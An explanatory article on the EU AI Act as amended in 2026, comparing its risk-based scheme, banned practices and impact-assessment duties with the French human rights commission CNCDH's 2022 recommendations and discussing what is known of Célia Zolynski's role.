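# Célia Zolynski on the EU AI Act and risk-based regulation

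## Who is Célia Zolynski, and what does the AI Act regulate?

Célia Zolynski is a French professor of private law at the Sorbonne Law School, part of Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. Her research covers digital law, intellectual property, market law and fundamental freedoms. She has served on several public bodies that advise the French state on these subjects, including the Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH), France's national human rights institution. In April 2022, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, the CNCDH adopted its *Opinion on the impact of artificial intelligence on fundamental rights*.

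The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since August 2024. It takes a risk-based approach, sorting AI systems by the harm they may cause and imposing heavier duties as the risk rises. A rights-based approach starts with the people affected and requires a justification for each interference with their rights. Lawyers usually assess that justification with a proportionality test, under which the interference must be suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it and proportionate to it. The CNCDH argued for the rights-based approach in 2022. It is harder to tell how far Zolynski shares its arguments, because the commission has 64 members and adopts its opinions collectively.

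### Work and public roles

According to Polytechnique Insights, an online magazine of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, Zolynski co-directs two bodies at Paris 1: a research department for intangible law (the law of data, creative works and other things without physical form) and the university's AI Observatory. The Observatory's work includes following public policy on AI. Its *Chronologie des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'intelligence artificielle* lists reports, opinions and strategies from French authorities, starting in March 2017. Zolynski also directs a master's programme in creative and digital law and sits on the education ministry's ethics committee for educational data, according to a profile from the CCNE, the national bioethics committee. Polytechnique Insights calls her an associate professor, but the CNCDH and the CCNE both write "professor",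 so the lower rank is probably a translation error.

The CNCDH advises the government on human rights and humanitarian law. Zolynski belongs to it as a "qualified" member, chosen for expertise rather than to represent an organisation. According to the CNCDH's *Appel à candidature* (2026), 30 of the 64 seats go to qualified members, 30 to representatives of associations and trade unions, and four to people who sit because of the office they hold. The prime minister appoints the first two groups for four years, and members may serve two further terms. The 2022–2026 term ended on 11 November 2026, and it is unclear whether Zolynski has a seat in the next one.

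The date Zolynski joined the CNCDH is also uncertain, which matters because the opinion of April 2022 belongs to an earlier term. The CNCDH's profile of her gives no starting date, but it was probably written in 2018 or 2019. The latest date in it is December 2017, and it omits the pilot committee on digital ethics, on which she also sat and which began work at the end of 2019. She was therefore probably a member well before the opinion.

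That pilot committee, the CNPEN, gave advice on the ethics of digital technology. A decree of 23 May 2024 created a permanent body for the same work, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique. Zolynski joined it on 4 September 2025 on the culture minister's proposal, according to the *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2025). Five of the other members, including the roboticist Raja Chatila and the magistrate Yannick Meneceur, had appeared before the CNCDH while it prepared its 2022 opinion.

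Zolynski also sits on the foresight committee of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The committee brings in outside experts to look at where digital technology and its uses are heading. She is also a qualified member of the CSPLA, the higher council for literary and artistic property, which advises the culture minister on copyright. Neither membership is dated, though both appear in the old CNCDH profile and the newer list. She served on the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), which advised the government on digital policy, from February 2016 to December 2017, and this is the only membership with known start and end dates.

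### How the Act works

The Act takes its regulatory methods from European product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must make sure that a lift or toy meets legal requirements before selling it. Its main treaty basis is Article 114, which allows the Union to harmonise national laws to support the single market. The Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but it does so largely by setting conditions for the sale and use of products.

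A high-risk system goes through roughly these steps. The provider, meaning the person or body that develops the system and places it on the market, must assess and reduce its risks, use good data, make the system log its activity, write technical documentation and allow for human oversight. The provider or an approved outside body then checks the system against these requirements in a conformity assessment. The provider can make this easier by following harmonised standards, because a system that meets these European technical standards is presumed to comply with the legal requirements they cover. Once the system is on sale, public authorities monitor the market, and the provider must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

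The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. Next are high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, which providers may sell if they meet the requirements just described. Chatbots carry a transparency risk, so people must be told that they are dealing with a machine. All remaining systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk and face no new rules. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU fall into this last group.

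A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product covered by the existing EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, as with the AI in a surgical robot. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers recruitment, education, credit, policing and border control, among other areas. The CNCDH thought this kind of list insufficient. The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or research purposes, according to the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024).

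General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are hard to place on a scale of uses because the same model can draft poems and screen job applications. The Act therefore gives them separate rules, and the CNIL's *Règlement IA*, a one-page diagram of the Act, shows them apart from the four risk levels. Providers of these models must respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model is capable or widespread enough to pose a systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can demand documents from these providers, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines.

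A deployer is the person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, and an affected person is anyone exposed to the system or subject to a decision based on it. If a software company sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the company is the provider, the chain is the deployer and the job applicant is the affected person. The 2021 proposal and the CNCDH opinion call the deployer the "user", so when the CNCDH asks for duties on "users", it generally means deployers like the supermarket chain, not applicants.

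### From the 2021 proposal to December 2026

The Commission published its draft of the Act in April 2021, and the CNCDH responded to that draft with an opinion on 7 April 2022. The opinion predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political agreement in December 2023. Days earlier, according to *Négociations sur le futur règlement sur l'IA* (2023), the CNCDH and the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman, were still pressing for fundamental rights and non-discrimination in the text. The Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most duties due to apply two years later.

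The timetable then changed. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus on AI", a set of amendments to simplify the Act's application. Negotiators agreed on a version on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the governments gave their final approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk uses would have started to apply.

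Lawmakers delayed the rules for Annex III uses by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products by twelve. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the harmonised standards were not ready and national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment had fallen behind, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amending regulation.

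| Duty | Applies from | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| AI literacy: providers and deployers support their staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a milder form since 27 July 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Transparency duties, for example for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
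| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | No |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | No |

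So the requirements for high-risk systems, which are the core of the risk-based scheme, do not yet bind anyone. Neither does the duty closest to the CNCDH's concerns, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Certain deployers, in particular bodies that provide public services, will have to assess which rights a high-risk system may infringe, and whether that is justified, before they start using it. Because this duty is in the chapter on high-risk systems, it has been postponed to December 2027 with the rest.

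If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A CV-sorting tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and is not changed would remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must instead comply by 2 August 2030.

### The 2022 opinion and its authorship

The CNCDH took up the subject of AI on its own initiative. It heard 36 people, including computer scientists, lawyers, trade unionists, a gendarmerie officer, representatives of the industry association Numeum, and a member of the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, before the plenary unanimously adopted the opinion. In its press release, *Intelligence artificielle et droits humains* (2022), the commission addressed its nineteen non-binding recommendations to France, which had a vote on the Act in the Council.

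A unanimous vote after such broad hearings is good evidence of the CNCDH's position, but weaker evidence of any one member's views. It means that nobody voted against the opinion, but it doesn't show who was present or how strongly each member felt about each of the nineteen points. The CNCDH's *Règlement intérieur* (2026) also makes the search for consensus a principle of the commission's work. These rules date from four years after the opinion, but a body made up of experts, unions, associations and religious currents could hardly have worked very differently in 2022. A member who joined the consensus may therefore have wanted a stricter or milder text.

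Zolynski may have drafted the opinion, but no rapporteur's name appears in its opening pages, summary of recommendations or list of people heard, and the press release has no named author. Her own absence from the list of people heard proves little, since a commission has no need to call its own member as a witness. The guess that she was rapporteur rests on her research on the regulation of algorithms, which would have made her an obvious choice.

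Texts under her own name are better evidence, especially articles or interviews by her alone. Polytechnique Insights singles out *Pour une nouvelle culture de l'attention* (2024), a book on regulating the attention economy that she wrote with Stefana Broadbent, Florian Forestier and Mehdi Khamassi. The CNCDH's profile refers more generally to her publications on digital law and on the relation between French and EU law, and to interdisciplinary working groups on data and algorithms that she leads. None of the profiles lists a signed article, an interview or a parliamentary hearing on the AI Act.

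## Why does Zolynski's human rights commission find a list of high-risk systems insufficient?

Annex III of the European Commission's 2021 draft sorted the high-risk uses of AI into eight areas. The CNCDH described this as a centralised assessment made in advance, because one institution decides for everybody which uses endanger fundamental rights. Its April 2022 opinion proposed supplementing the list with an assessment by each public body or company that wants to use an AI system.

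These are the CNCDH's arguments. It is unclear whether Zolynski has assessed the risk-based approach, or the final Act as a whole, in an article or interview of her own. If she has, it is most likely in a French law journal.

### Three objections to the list

Technology changes faster than the law, so a list may miss uses that already cause concern or soon will. The draft allowed the European Commission to add to the list, but the CNCDH pointed out that this could take six months and that the Parliament or the Council could object. Six months is short compared with ordinary legislation, but Article 7 sets a stricter limit, which the final Act kept. The European Commission may add a use only if it falls within one of the eight listed areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Covering a harmful use outside those areas would require a new law. The 2021 list had at least one gap,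 the pricing of life and health insurance, which negotiators added to the 2024 list.

The CNCDH also worried about risks that appear only during development or use, especially with machine learning. It gave the example of a chatbot that Microsoft released on social media in 2016, which soon posted racist abuse because hostile users had steered it that way. A 2023 French Senate report similarly argues that AI fits poorly with the usual methods of preventing risk, because it rests on statistical models and may go on "learning" while in use. The same difficulty affects any assessment made before use, including the one the CNCDH proposed, which is why the CNCDH also wanted deployers to keep monitoring their systems.

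The CNCDH's main objection was that the draft placed most duties on providers and few on deployers, even though the deployer decides what the system is for and whom it affects. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already required deployers to carry out a data protection impact assessment if they processed personal data in risky ways. The CNCDH thought this requirement was too narrow, because many AI systems run on data that doesn't identify anyone and the harm can go beyond privacy and discrimination.

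### An assessment by the deployer

The CNCDH therefore wanted the deployer to study a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The study would make the deployer responsible for choosing the system. It could also start a discussion with employees, customers or users of a public service about whether to use the system at all. It would leave a record for later monitoring and for people who want to understand a decision about them.

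The deployer would first state the system's purpose and identify the rights it might affect. If there were risks, the deployer would estimate how probable and severe they were. The provider might have to supply information for this, such as the training data or the available settings, and the deployer would have to justify the settings it chose.

The deployer would then have to apply a proportionality test, which asks whether the task needs an AI system, whether the system suits the purpose, and whether the expected benefits justify the possible infringement of rights, including the environmental impact. The opinion gives two versions of the necessity test. In the passage on impact assessments, the deployer has to show what the system adds to the previous way of working. An earlier passage, which draws on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, requires that no other means less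 harmful to freedom be available, a stricter test that a system could easily fail even if it passed the first.

Finally, the deployer would describe how it will monitor the system and reduce the risks. The result would also determine how far it must consult other people before deciding. The CNCDH suggested three levels:

- **High**, for all processing that affects people's rights: the deployer consults all stakeholders, including staff representatives, associations of consumers or public service users, and associations of disadvantaged people.
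- **Moderate**, for processing that does not directly affect rights, such as software for managing staff leave: the same consultation is optional, and affected people or their representatives can request it.
- **Low**: affected people or their representatives can ask to see the assessment.

Like the Act, the CNCDH's scheme grades duties by risk and assesses risk in terms of probability and severity. But under the Act, the European Commission judges a type of use years in advance, by the harm it could cause. Under the CNCDH's scheme, the deployer would judge a particular system in its actual setting and would have to justify any interference with rights.

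The opinion names no authority to check the deployer's choice of level, and a deployer that wants to avoid a consultation has a reason to choose a low one. The proposed duty also seems to cover every user of AI. Read literally, it would require even a small shop with a spam filter to write down the filter's purpose and consider which rights it affects.

### An illustration: choosing whom to check for benefit fraud

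The CNCDH mentioned social security benefits among the fields where deployers should make this assessment. It also noted that the Defender of Rights had warned in 2017 about discrimination by algorithms that select people for fraud checks. All figures in the following illustration are invented.

A housing benefit office checks 10,000 of its 200,000 claimants at random each year and finds 400 false claims. A software company offers a system that gives every claimant a risk score. In a trial with the same number of checks, the system finds 1,000 false claims. But single parents are 20% of claimants and 50% of the people selected, so the office would check 5,000 of them instead of about 2,000.

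The office states that its purpose is to find false claims, and identifies the rights at stake: privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and access to social benefits. It then asks the company about the training data. The model was trained on old investigations at other offices, where staff had chosen which households to look into. If they had mostly looked into single parents, the model may have learned the staff's habits as well as the signs of fraud. The company says the office can switch off the data on household composition, so the office must justify leaving it on.

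The system is suitable because it finds more false claims than random checks do. It also reduces the number of honest claimants checked from 9,600 to 9,000. A simple cost-benefit comparison would probably favour it.

Suppose the office could find 900 false claims by comparing declared incomes with tax records, without scoring anyone, and would select single parents roughly in proportion to their numbers. The scoring system would then add only 100 cases, and to justify it under the stricter necessity test, the office would have to weigh those cases against 3,000 extra checks on single parents. At least 4,000 of the 5,000 single parents selected by the system would have made honest claims, because it finds only 1,000 false ones in total.

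The office might abandon the system, or test it again without the household data. If it still wanted to go ahead, it would have to plan its monitoring, for example by keeping some random checks for comparison. The system affects people's rights, so the level is high. Before deciding, the office would have to consult its staff representatives, claimants' associations and groups that represent people in poverty, though the opinion does not give these groups a veto.

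### The same office under the final Act

Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Whether a system is covered can depend on how the list is worded. The office could argue that its system falls outside the list because it only chooses which files a person will read, though this argument is weak because the purpose of the checks is to stop or reclaim payments.

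Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to a supermarket chain that uses AI to sort CVs, although recruitment is a high-risk use.

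Article 27 would require the housing office to describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and what specific harm they may suffer. The office would also have to describe its arrangements for human oversight and complaints, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It would not have to show that it needs the system. The office could record the effect on single parents, describe its complaints procedure and go ahead without considering the tax records.

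Data protection law partly fills this gap. A data protection impact assessment under the GDPR must cover the necessity and proportionality of the processing, and scoring 200,000 benefit claimants would almost certainly require one. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's amending law, a deployer may now insert parts of its data protection assessment into the fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them. The AI Office must also provide a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool. The 2024 rules on which deployers must carry out a fundamental rights assessment, and what it must contain, did not change.

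| | CNCDH's proposal of 2022 | AI Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Every deployer | Public bodies, private bodies providing public services, and deployers that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance |
| Which systems | All AI systems, in more depth if there are risks | High-risk uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Necessity and proportionality | Part of the assessment | Not in Article 27, but in the GDPR for risky processing of personal data |
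| Consultation | Expected at the high level, on request at the moderate level | Encouraged in a recital, which does not bind |
| Who learns the result | Stakeholders during consultation, or affected people on request | The market surveillance authority; public bodies also register a summary |

If the company puts the system on the market before 2 December 2027, the office may have until 2 August 2030 to comply, as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

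### The exemption in Article 6(3) and the appeal of December 2023

During the negotiations, lawmakers added an exemption to the list. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This can be the case, for example, if the system performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Because the housing office's system scores individual claimants, it would stay high-risk even if the company described the scoring as preparatory work.

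The exemption allows more attention to individual cases, which the CNCDH had found lacking in the list. But it leaves the judgement to the provider, who has a commercial interest in the outcome. On 20 November 2023, Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and of national human rights institutions, urged the negotiators to drop the exemption and return to the European Commission's original list. They argued that technology companies lacked the necessary knowledge of fundamental rights and would have a reason to play down risks.

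The CNCDH and the Defender of Rights supported the networks' statement in a joint appeal on 5 December, *Négociations sur le futur règlement sur l'IA*. They emphasised four demands: wider bans on biometric systems and predictive policing, individual and collective rights of complaint, the Parliament's version of the impact assessment, and strong independent control of foundation models (large models trained on vast amounts of raw data). The exemption was not among them, so the CNCDH backed a defence of the list it had criticised in 2022 but did not make it a priority. The two positions are compatible if the list is a minimum that providers cannot escape and the deployer's assessment is required in addition.

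The appeal had some success on impact assessments, since the European Commission's draft had not required them. But Equinet and ENNHRI had wanted public and private deployers to repeat the assessment throughout a system's life, with contributions from equality bodies, human rights institutions and civil society. Article 27 applies to only some private deployers. Deployers it covers must update the assessment when circumstances change, but they don't have to seek outside contributions.

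The 2026 amendment reduced the information that providers must register when they rely on the exemption. They must still document their reasons, which national authorities can request. But the register will probably be less useful to outsiders looking for doubtful cases.

### How providers and deployers classify their own systems

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), gives some evidence of how this works in practice. FRA's researchers held 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025: 11 with providers, 10 with deployers, five with people from organisations that were both, and 12 with experts. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and it leaves out France. The high-risk rules did not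 yet apply, and the interviewees had no official guidance on them.

Even so, some interviewees denied that their systems were high-risk, although the researchers had chosen systems that looked high-risk, and in some cases people disagreed about the same system. One thought that a system could not be high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another thought that existing safeguards had ruled out every risk, but the Act contains neither exception. The provider of a system that tests young children's reading said that the system performed only a narrow procedural task within a larger one.

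Some of this confusion would exist even without Article 6(3). FRA cites a 2023 review by Applied AI of more than 100 business systems, done before lawmakers agreed on the exemption. The reviewers classed 18% as high-risk and could not tell whether another 40% were high-risk or low-risk. A plain list therefore offers less legal certainty than the two European networks claimed.

The interviews support the CNCDH's view that classification on paper is unreliable. But they also cast doubt on its remedy, because deployers did no better than providers. None of the interviewed providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in policing mentioned the presumption of innocence. An impact assessment by people who have never considered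 these rights will probably miss them too. FRA concluded that self-assessment works only with independent oversight by bodies that have enough money and expertise. The CNCDH's consultations would bring in outsiders with relevant experience, but a claimants' association, for example, cannot inspect a model or order an office to stop using it.

### Risk and rights

Criticism of the fixed list also comes from people who want less regulation. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024), a law professor at the University of Tartu, defends the risk-based approach but argues that the Act does not really follow it. He objects that the Act does not weigh risks against benefits, makes little use of empirical evidence and has closed categories instead of case-by-case classification. He thinks this leads to too much regulation in some areas and too little in others. The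 technology industry association CCIA Europe supported the paper, so the complaint of over-regulation deserves some caution, though the arguments should be judged on their merits.

Ebers and the CNCDH agree that a category fixed in advance can be wrong for a particular system. Ebers wants to bring the Act closer to actual risks through guidelines, amendments to the list and technical standards, which could result in lighter duties, while the CNCDH would add a duty for deployers. Their tests can also give different results. The housing office's scoring system might pass a comparison of risks and benefits because it finds more fraud and troubles fewer honest claimants, but it could fail the strict necessity test because the tax records work nearly as well.

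His criticism about benefits and evidence applies better to the original list than to later changes, because Article 7 requires the European Commission to consider both documented harm and expected benefits when it adds a use to the list.

French senators were closer to the European Commission than the CNCDH was. On 30 March 2023, the European affairs committee of the French Senate (2023) unanimously endorsed harmonised rules across all sectors and a list of banned practices. A draft resolution of the French Senate stressed the importance of AI for business competitiveness and efficient public services, but said its spread must not weaken fundamental rights. The senators' interest in competitiveness points to a drawback of the CNCDH's plan. If every deployer must carry out an assessment, they will repeat similar work thousands of times, while a list lets the provider do much of it once. Article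 27 reduces the repetition by letting deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases.

Pavlidis, a law professor at Neapolis University Pafos in Cyprus, reads the Act more favourably. *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (2026) argues that fundamental rights already work as legal thresholds and procedural triggers within the risk-based scheme. Article 6(3) fits this description because a significant risk to rights rules out the exemption. Article 27 also fits, since it requires an impact assessment for certain high-risk uses.

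But once the housing office has completed its assessment and notified the authority, Article 27 does not oblige it to justify interfering with claimants' rights by proving that the scoring system is necessary. A claimant could still raise the point in court, because limits on rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights must be necessary and proportionate. By then the office would already be using the scores, whereas the CNCDH wanted it to establish before the first check whether the system was necessary.

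## Which uses of AI should be banned, and how far did the final Act go?

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's 2021 draft banned harmful manipulation, social scoring by public authorities, and live remote biometric identification by the police, which identifies people at a distance by traits such as face, voice or gait. In its 2022 opinion, the CNCDH agreed that some uses of AI should be banned and called these "red lines". It wanted to widen all three bans and add one on emotion recognition.

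| Subject | CNCDH's recommendation of 2022 | AI Act of 2024 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative interfaces | Ban if they exploit people's vulnerabilities to their detriment | Ban on AI manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Partly |
| Social scoring | Ban for authorities and companies | Ban for both, if the score leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment | Mostly |
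| Live biometric identification | Ban for everyone, except against serious and imminent threats | Ban for law enforcement, with three exceptions | Partly |
| Identification from recordings | The same ban | Allowed as a high-risk use | No |
| Emotion recognition | Ban, unless it strengthens people's independence or rights | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly |
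| AI in court | Further study | Allowed as a high-risk use | No ban requested |

It is unclear whether Zolynski has taken her own position on these bans. Her co-written book on the attention economy, *Pour une nouvelle culture de l'attention*, is the most likely place to find her views on manipulative design.

### Manipulation

The 2021 draft would have banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or exploit weaknesses due to age or disability. Both bans would have applied only if the system distorted a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

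The CNCDH objected that terms such as "substantial" distortion ("material" in the English draft) and "subliminal" left the reach of the ban uncertain. The ban might cover much ordinary web design. A "nudge" steers people towards a choice, as when a shop labels a product "popular". A "sludge" makes a choice harder, as when a website lets people accept all cookies with one button but makes the settings complicated. The CNCDH was especially concerned about interfaces in which an algorithm responds to each person's reactions to exploit their weaknesses. It recommended banning interfaces that have the purpose or effect of manipulating people in this way, to their detriment.

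The final text of Article 5, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is broader than the draft. It adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", protects people in a vulnerable social or economic situation, and covers the effect of a technique as well as its purpose. The harm no longer has to be physical or psychological, but it must be significant. If a shopping site detected that a customer was anxious and showed them a false countdown, and they spent €20 on something they didn't want, the CNCDH's ban would apply, but the harm would probably be too small for Article 5. If a gambling app did the same to someone in debt who then lost their savings, Article 5 might well apply.

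In its first yearly review of the bans, *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026), the European Commission concluded that Article 5 already covers the most harmful deceptive interfaces and addictive designs. It added that consumer law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may cover others.

Both words the CNCDH criticised are still in the French text, so the vagueness remains. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur says in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment and that the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. The CNCDH's own wording would hardly be easier to apply, because a court would still have to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation.

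### Social scoring

The draft banned social scoring only when done by public authorities or on their behalf. The CNCDH pointed out that private companies such as social networks also hold large amounts of personal data and can score people. Like the European data protection authorities, it wanted the ban to apply to everyone.

Lawmakers accepted this, and Article 5 now applies to anyone who rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It bans only scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A bank may therefore still score borrowers by their repayment record. The housing benefit office in the earlier example could break the ban if its software chose claimants for fraud checks based on their social media posts.

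The CNCDH had asked for a ban on "any type" of social scoring. Taken literally, that could have outlawed ordinary credit scoring, so the two conditions are a sensible limit. They also add a form of proportionality test to the ban.

### Biometric identification

The CNCDH's main concern was anonymity in public places. To find one wanted person in a crowd, a system has to scan the faces of everyone who passes, and people who expect this may stay away from a demonstration. The CNCDH argued that identification from recordings has the same deterrent effect, since demonstrators know that someone could identify them later. It therefore wanted to ban both live identification and identification from recordings.

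It also criticised the draft for leaving preventive uses outside the ban. This objection seems mistaken, because the draft defined law enforcement to include preventing crime and threats to public security. The misunderstanding may come from the French text, which used the phrase *fins répressives*, suggesting the punishment of offences after the fact. The draft did leave a gap, because the ban did not apply to private operators such as shops. The final Act keeps this gap and leaves those operators to data protection law.

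The draft allowed the police to use live identification for three purposes. The CNCDH accepted two of them, subject to strict supervision: searching for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children, and preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety. Its formal recommendation mentions only the threat, although the CNCDH accepts both purposes in the reasoning just above it. The CNCDH also added threats to vital facilities, which the final Act does not list, so on this point it would have allowed more than the Act does.

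The third purpose was finding or prosecuting people suspected of any of more than thirty offences, taken from the EU's rules on the European arrest warrant, including fraud, forgery of documents and trafficking in stolen vehicles. The CNCDH thought such a wide exception would make the ban much less effective.

Lawmakers shortened the list to sixteen offences, in Annex II of the Act. It includes murder, rape, terrorism, armed robbery and environmental crime, but no longer covers fraud, forgery or stolen vehicles. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the draft. But they loosened the exception for terrorism, which now covers a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of an attack even if it is not imminent.

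### Conditions for police use

Suppose the police want to use the cameras in a railway station to look for a missing child. National law must first allow this kind of use, because the Act only permits countries to authorise it. The police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database, though in an emergency they can register it later. A judge or an independent authority must then approve the search. In urgent cases the police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and delete everything if they don't get it. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and the approval must limit the time and place to what is strictly necessary.

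This goes further than the assessment the CNCDH wanted for AI in general, because someone other than the deployer must first find the use necessary and proportionate. As worded, Article 5 also already requires an impact assessment here, although the general duty to carry one out does not apply until December 2027.

The rules for recordings are much weaker. Under Article 26(10), police looking for a particular suspect in recorded footage need approval from a court or an administrative authority, which they must request within 48 hours. They do not need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. This exemption would probably apply if a camera films a robber and the police compare the face with a database to get a name. The Act also forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person.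 These rules are part of the high-risk chapter, so they too start only in December 2027. Until then, police use depends on national law and data protection law.

### The case for police use

Supporters of these technologies point out that France has far too few people to watch its surveillance cameras, which number about 90,000 according to an estimate in the CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024). Promoters of algorithmic video analysis, software that flags events such as a fire or a dense crowd, say it can make up for this shortage. A similar argument applies to identification, since no officer can compare every face in a station with a photograph of a missing child. The Act requires the police and the approving authority to consider how much harm could follow if the system were not used.

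France tested video analysis, without facial recognition, at the 2024 Paris Olympics. In *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), the French Senate's law committee called security at the Games an undeniable success and used the headline to call for "extra time" for the technology. But tens of thousands of police officers were also at the Games, so we can't tell much from the event's safety about what the software contributed.

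The CNCDH did not ask for a ban on video analysis, because the effect on rights depends on what the software looks for. Detecting a fire is harmless, unlike automatically following a person from camera to camera. The CNCDH objected to detecting some of the eight events chosen for the Olympic trial, including people walking against the usual direction, because this treats harmless behaviour as suspicious. It wanted the law to require that surveillance cameras be necessary and proportionate, and joined the CNIL in calling for a public debate on the software.

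In the same opinion, the CNCDH found that lawmakers had narrowed some exceptions in the final biometric rules but still left wide scope for using the technology. It renewed its call for a ban, with an exception only for serious and imminent threats. The formal recommendation now covers only live identification, while the reasoning covers remote identification in general. The CNCDH gave no reason for dropping identification from recordings, so this was more likely loose drafting than a change of mind.

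The plenary adopted that opinion unanimously on 20 June 2024. Zolynski's name does not appear in its main text or among the people heard, so it is no better evidence of her personal views than the 2022 opinion. The CNCDH (2025) discussed the Olympic trial again in October 2025 and urged members of parliament to be extremely vigilant about the bill for the 2030 Winter Games. It is unclear whether she contributed to either text.

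### Emotion recognition

The 2021 draft did not ban emotion recognition. The CNCDH objected that the technology rests on the doubtful premise that a person's face or body language reveals what they feel. It cited a Council of Europe committee that had found no solid scientific evidence for this. The CNCDH thought that even if better software made fewer errors, the technology could still be inappropriate, especially for selecting people.

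The CNCDH recommended a general ban on emotion recognition, with an exception for uses that strengthen people's independence or make their rights more effective. Its examples were learning activities for people with disabilities and companion robots for the elderly. This is a little inconsistent, because a system that cannot read emotions will misread a disabled pupil as well as a job applicant. But the CNCDH may have reasoned that a mistake in a learning exercise does less harm than a lost job.

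The final Act starts from the opposite position, allowing emotion recognition except at work and in education, where it is legal only for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use it on customers, but an employer may not use it to watch staff for signs of boredom. The Act is stricter than the CNCDH's proposal in one respect, because a school could use the learning aid for disabled pupils only if it counted as medical.

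Outside work and education, emotion recognition is a high-risk use. Several respondents to a 2025 European Commission consultation wanted to ban it in sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for a ban, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules failed to protect fundamental rights. Those rules had not started to apply, so nobody could have collected such evidence. For now, the Act's main protection is a duty to tell people that a system is analysing their emotions. This duty has applied since August 2026, with exceptions for criminal investigations.

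### AI in court

The CNCDH made a strong case against AI in courts but did not recommend a ban. Software used in the United States to predict whether convicted people will reoffend can be a trade secret, so neither the judge nor the defendant can examine how it reaches its result. French law already forbids basing a judgment about someone's behaviour on automated profiling of their personality. Even with safeguards, overworked judges might follow the software's result almost every time, and the people before them might doubt their impartiality.

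The CNCDH was more open to simple tools that help judges calculate compensation, provided they do not use machine learning, which it considered too opaque. It noted that the justice ministry had ended its own experiment, DataJust, in January 2022. The ministry had found that too many factors affect compensation for injuries and that checking for bias would take too many resources. In its formal recommendation, the CNCDH asked only for more study of what AI can and cannot contribute to court proceedings.

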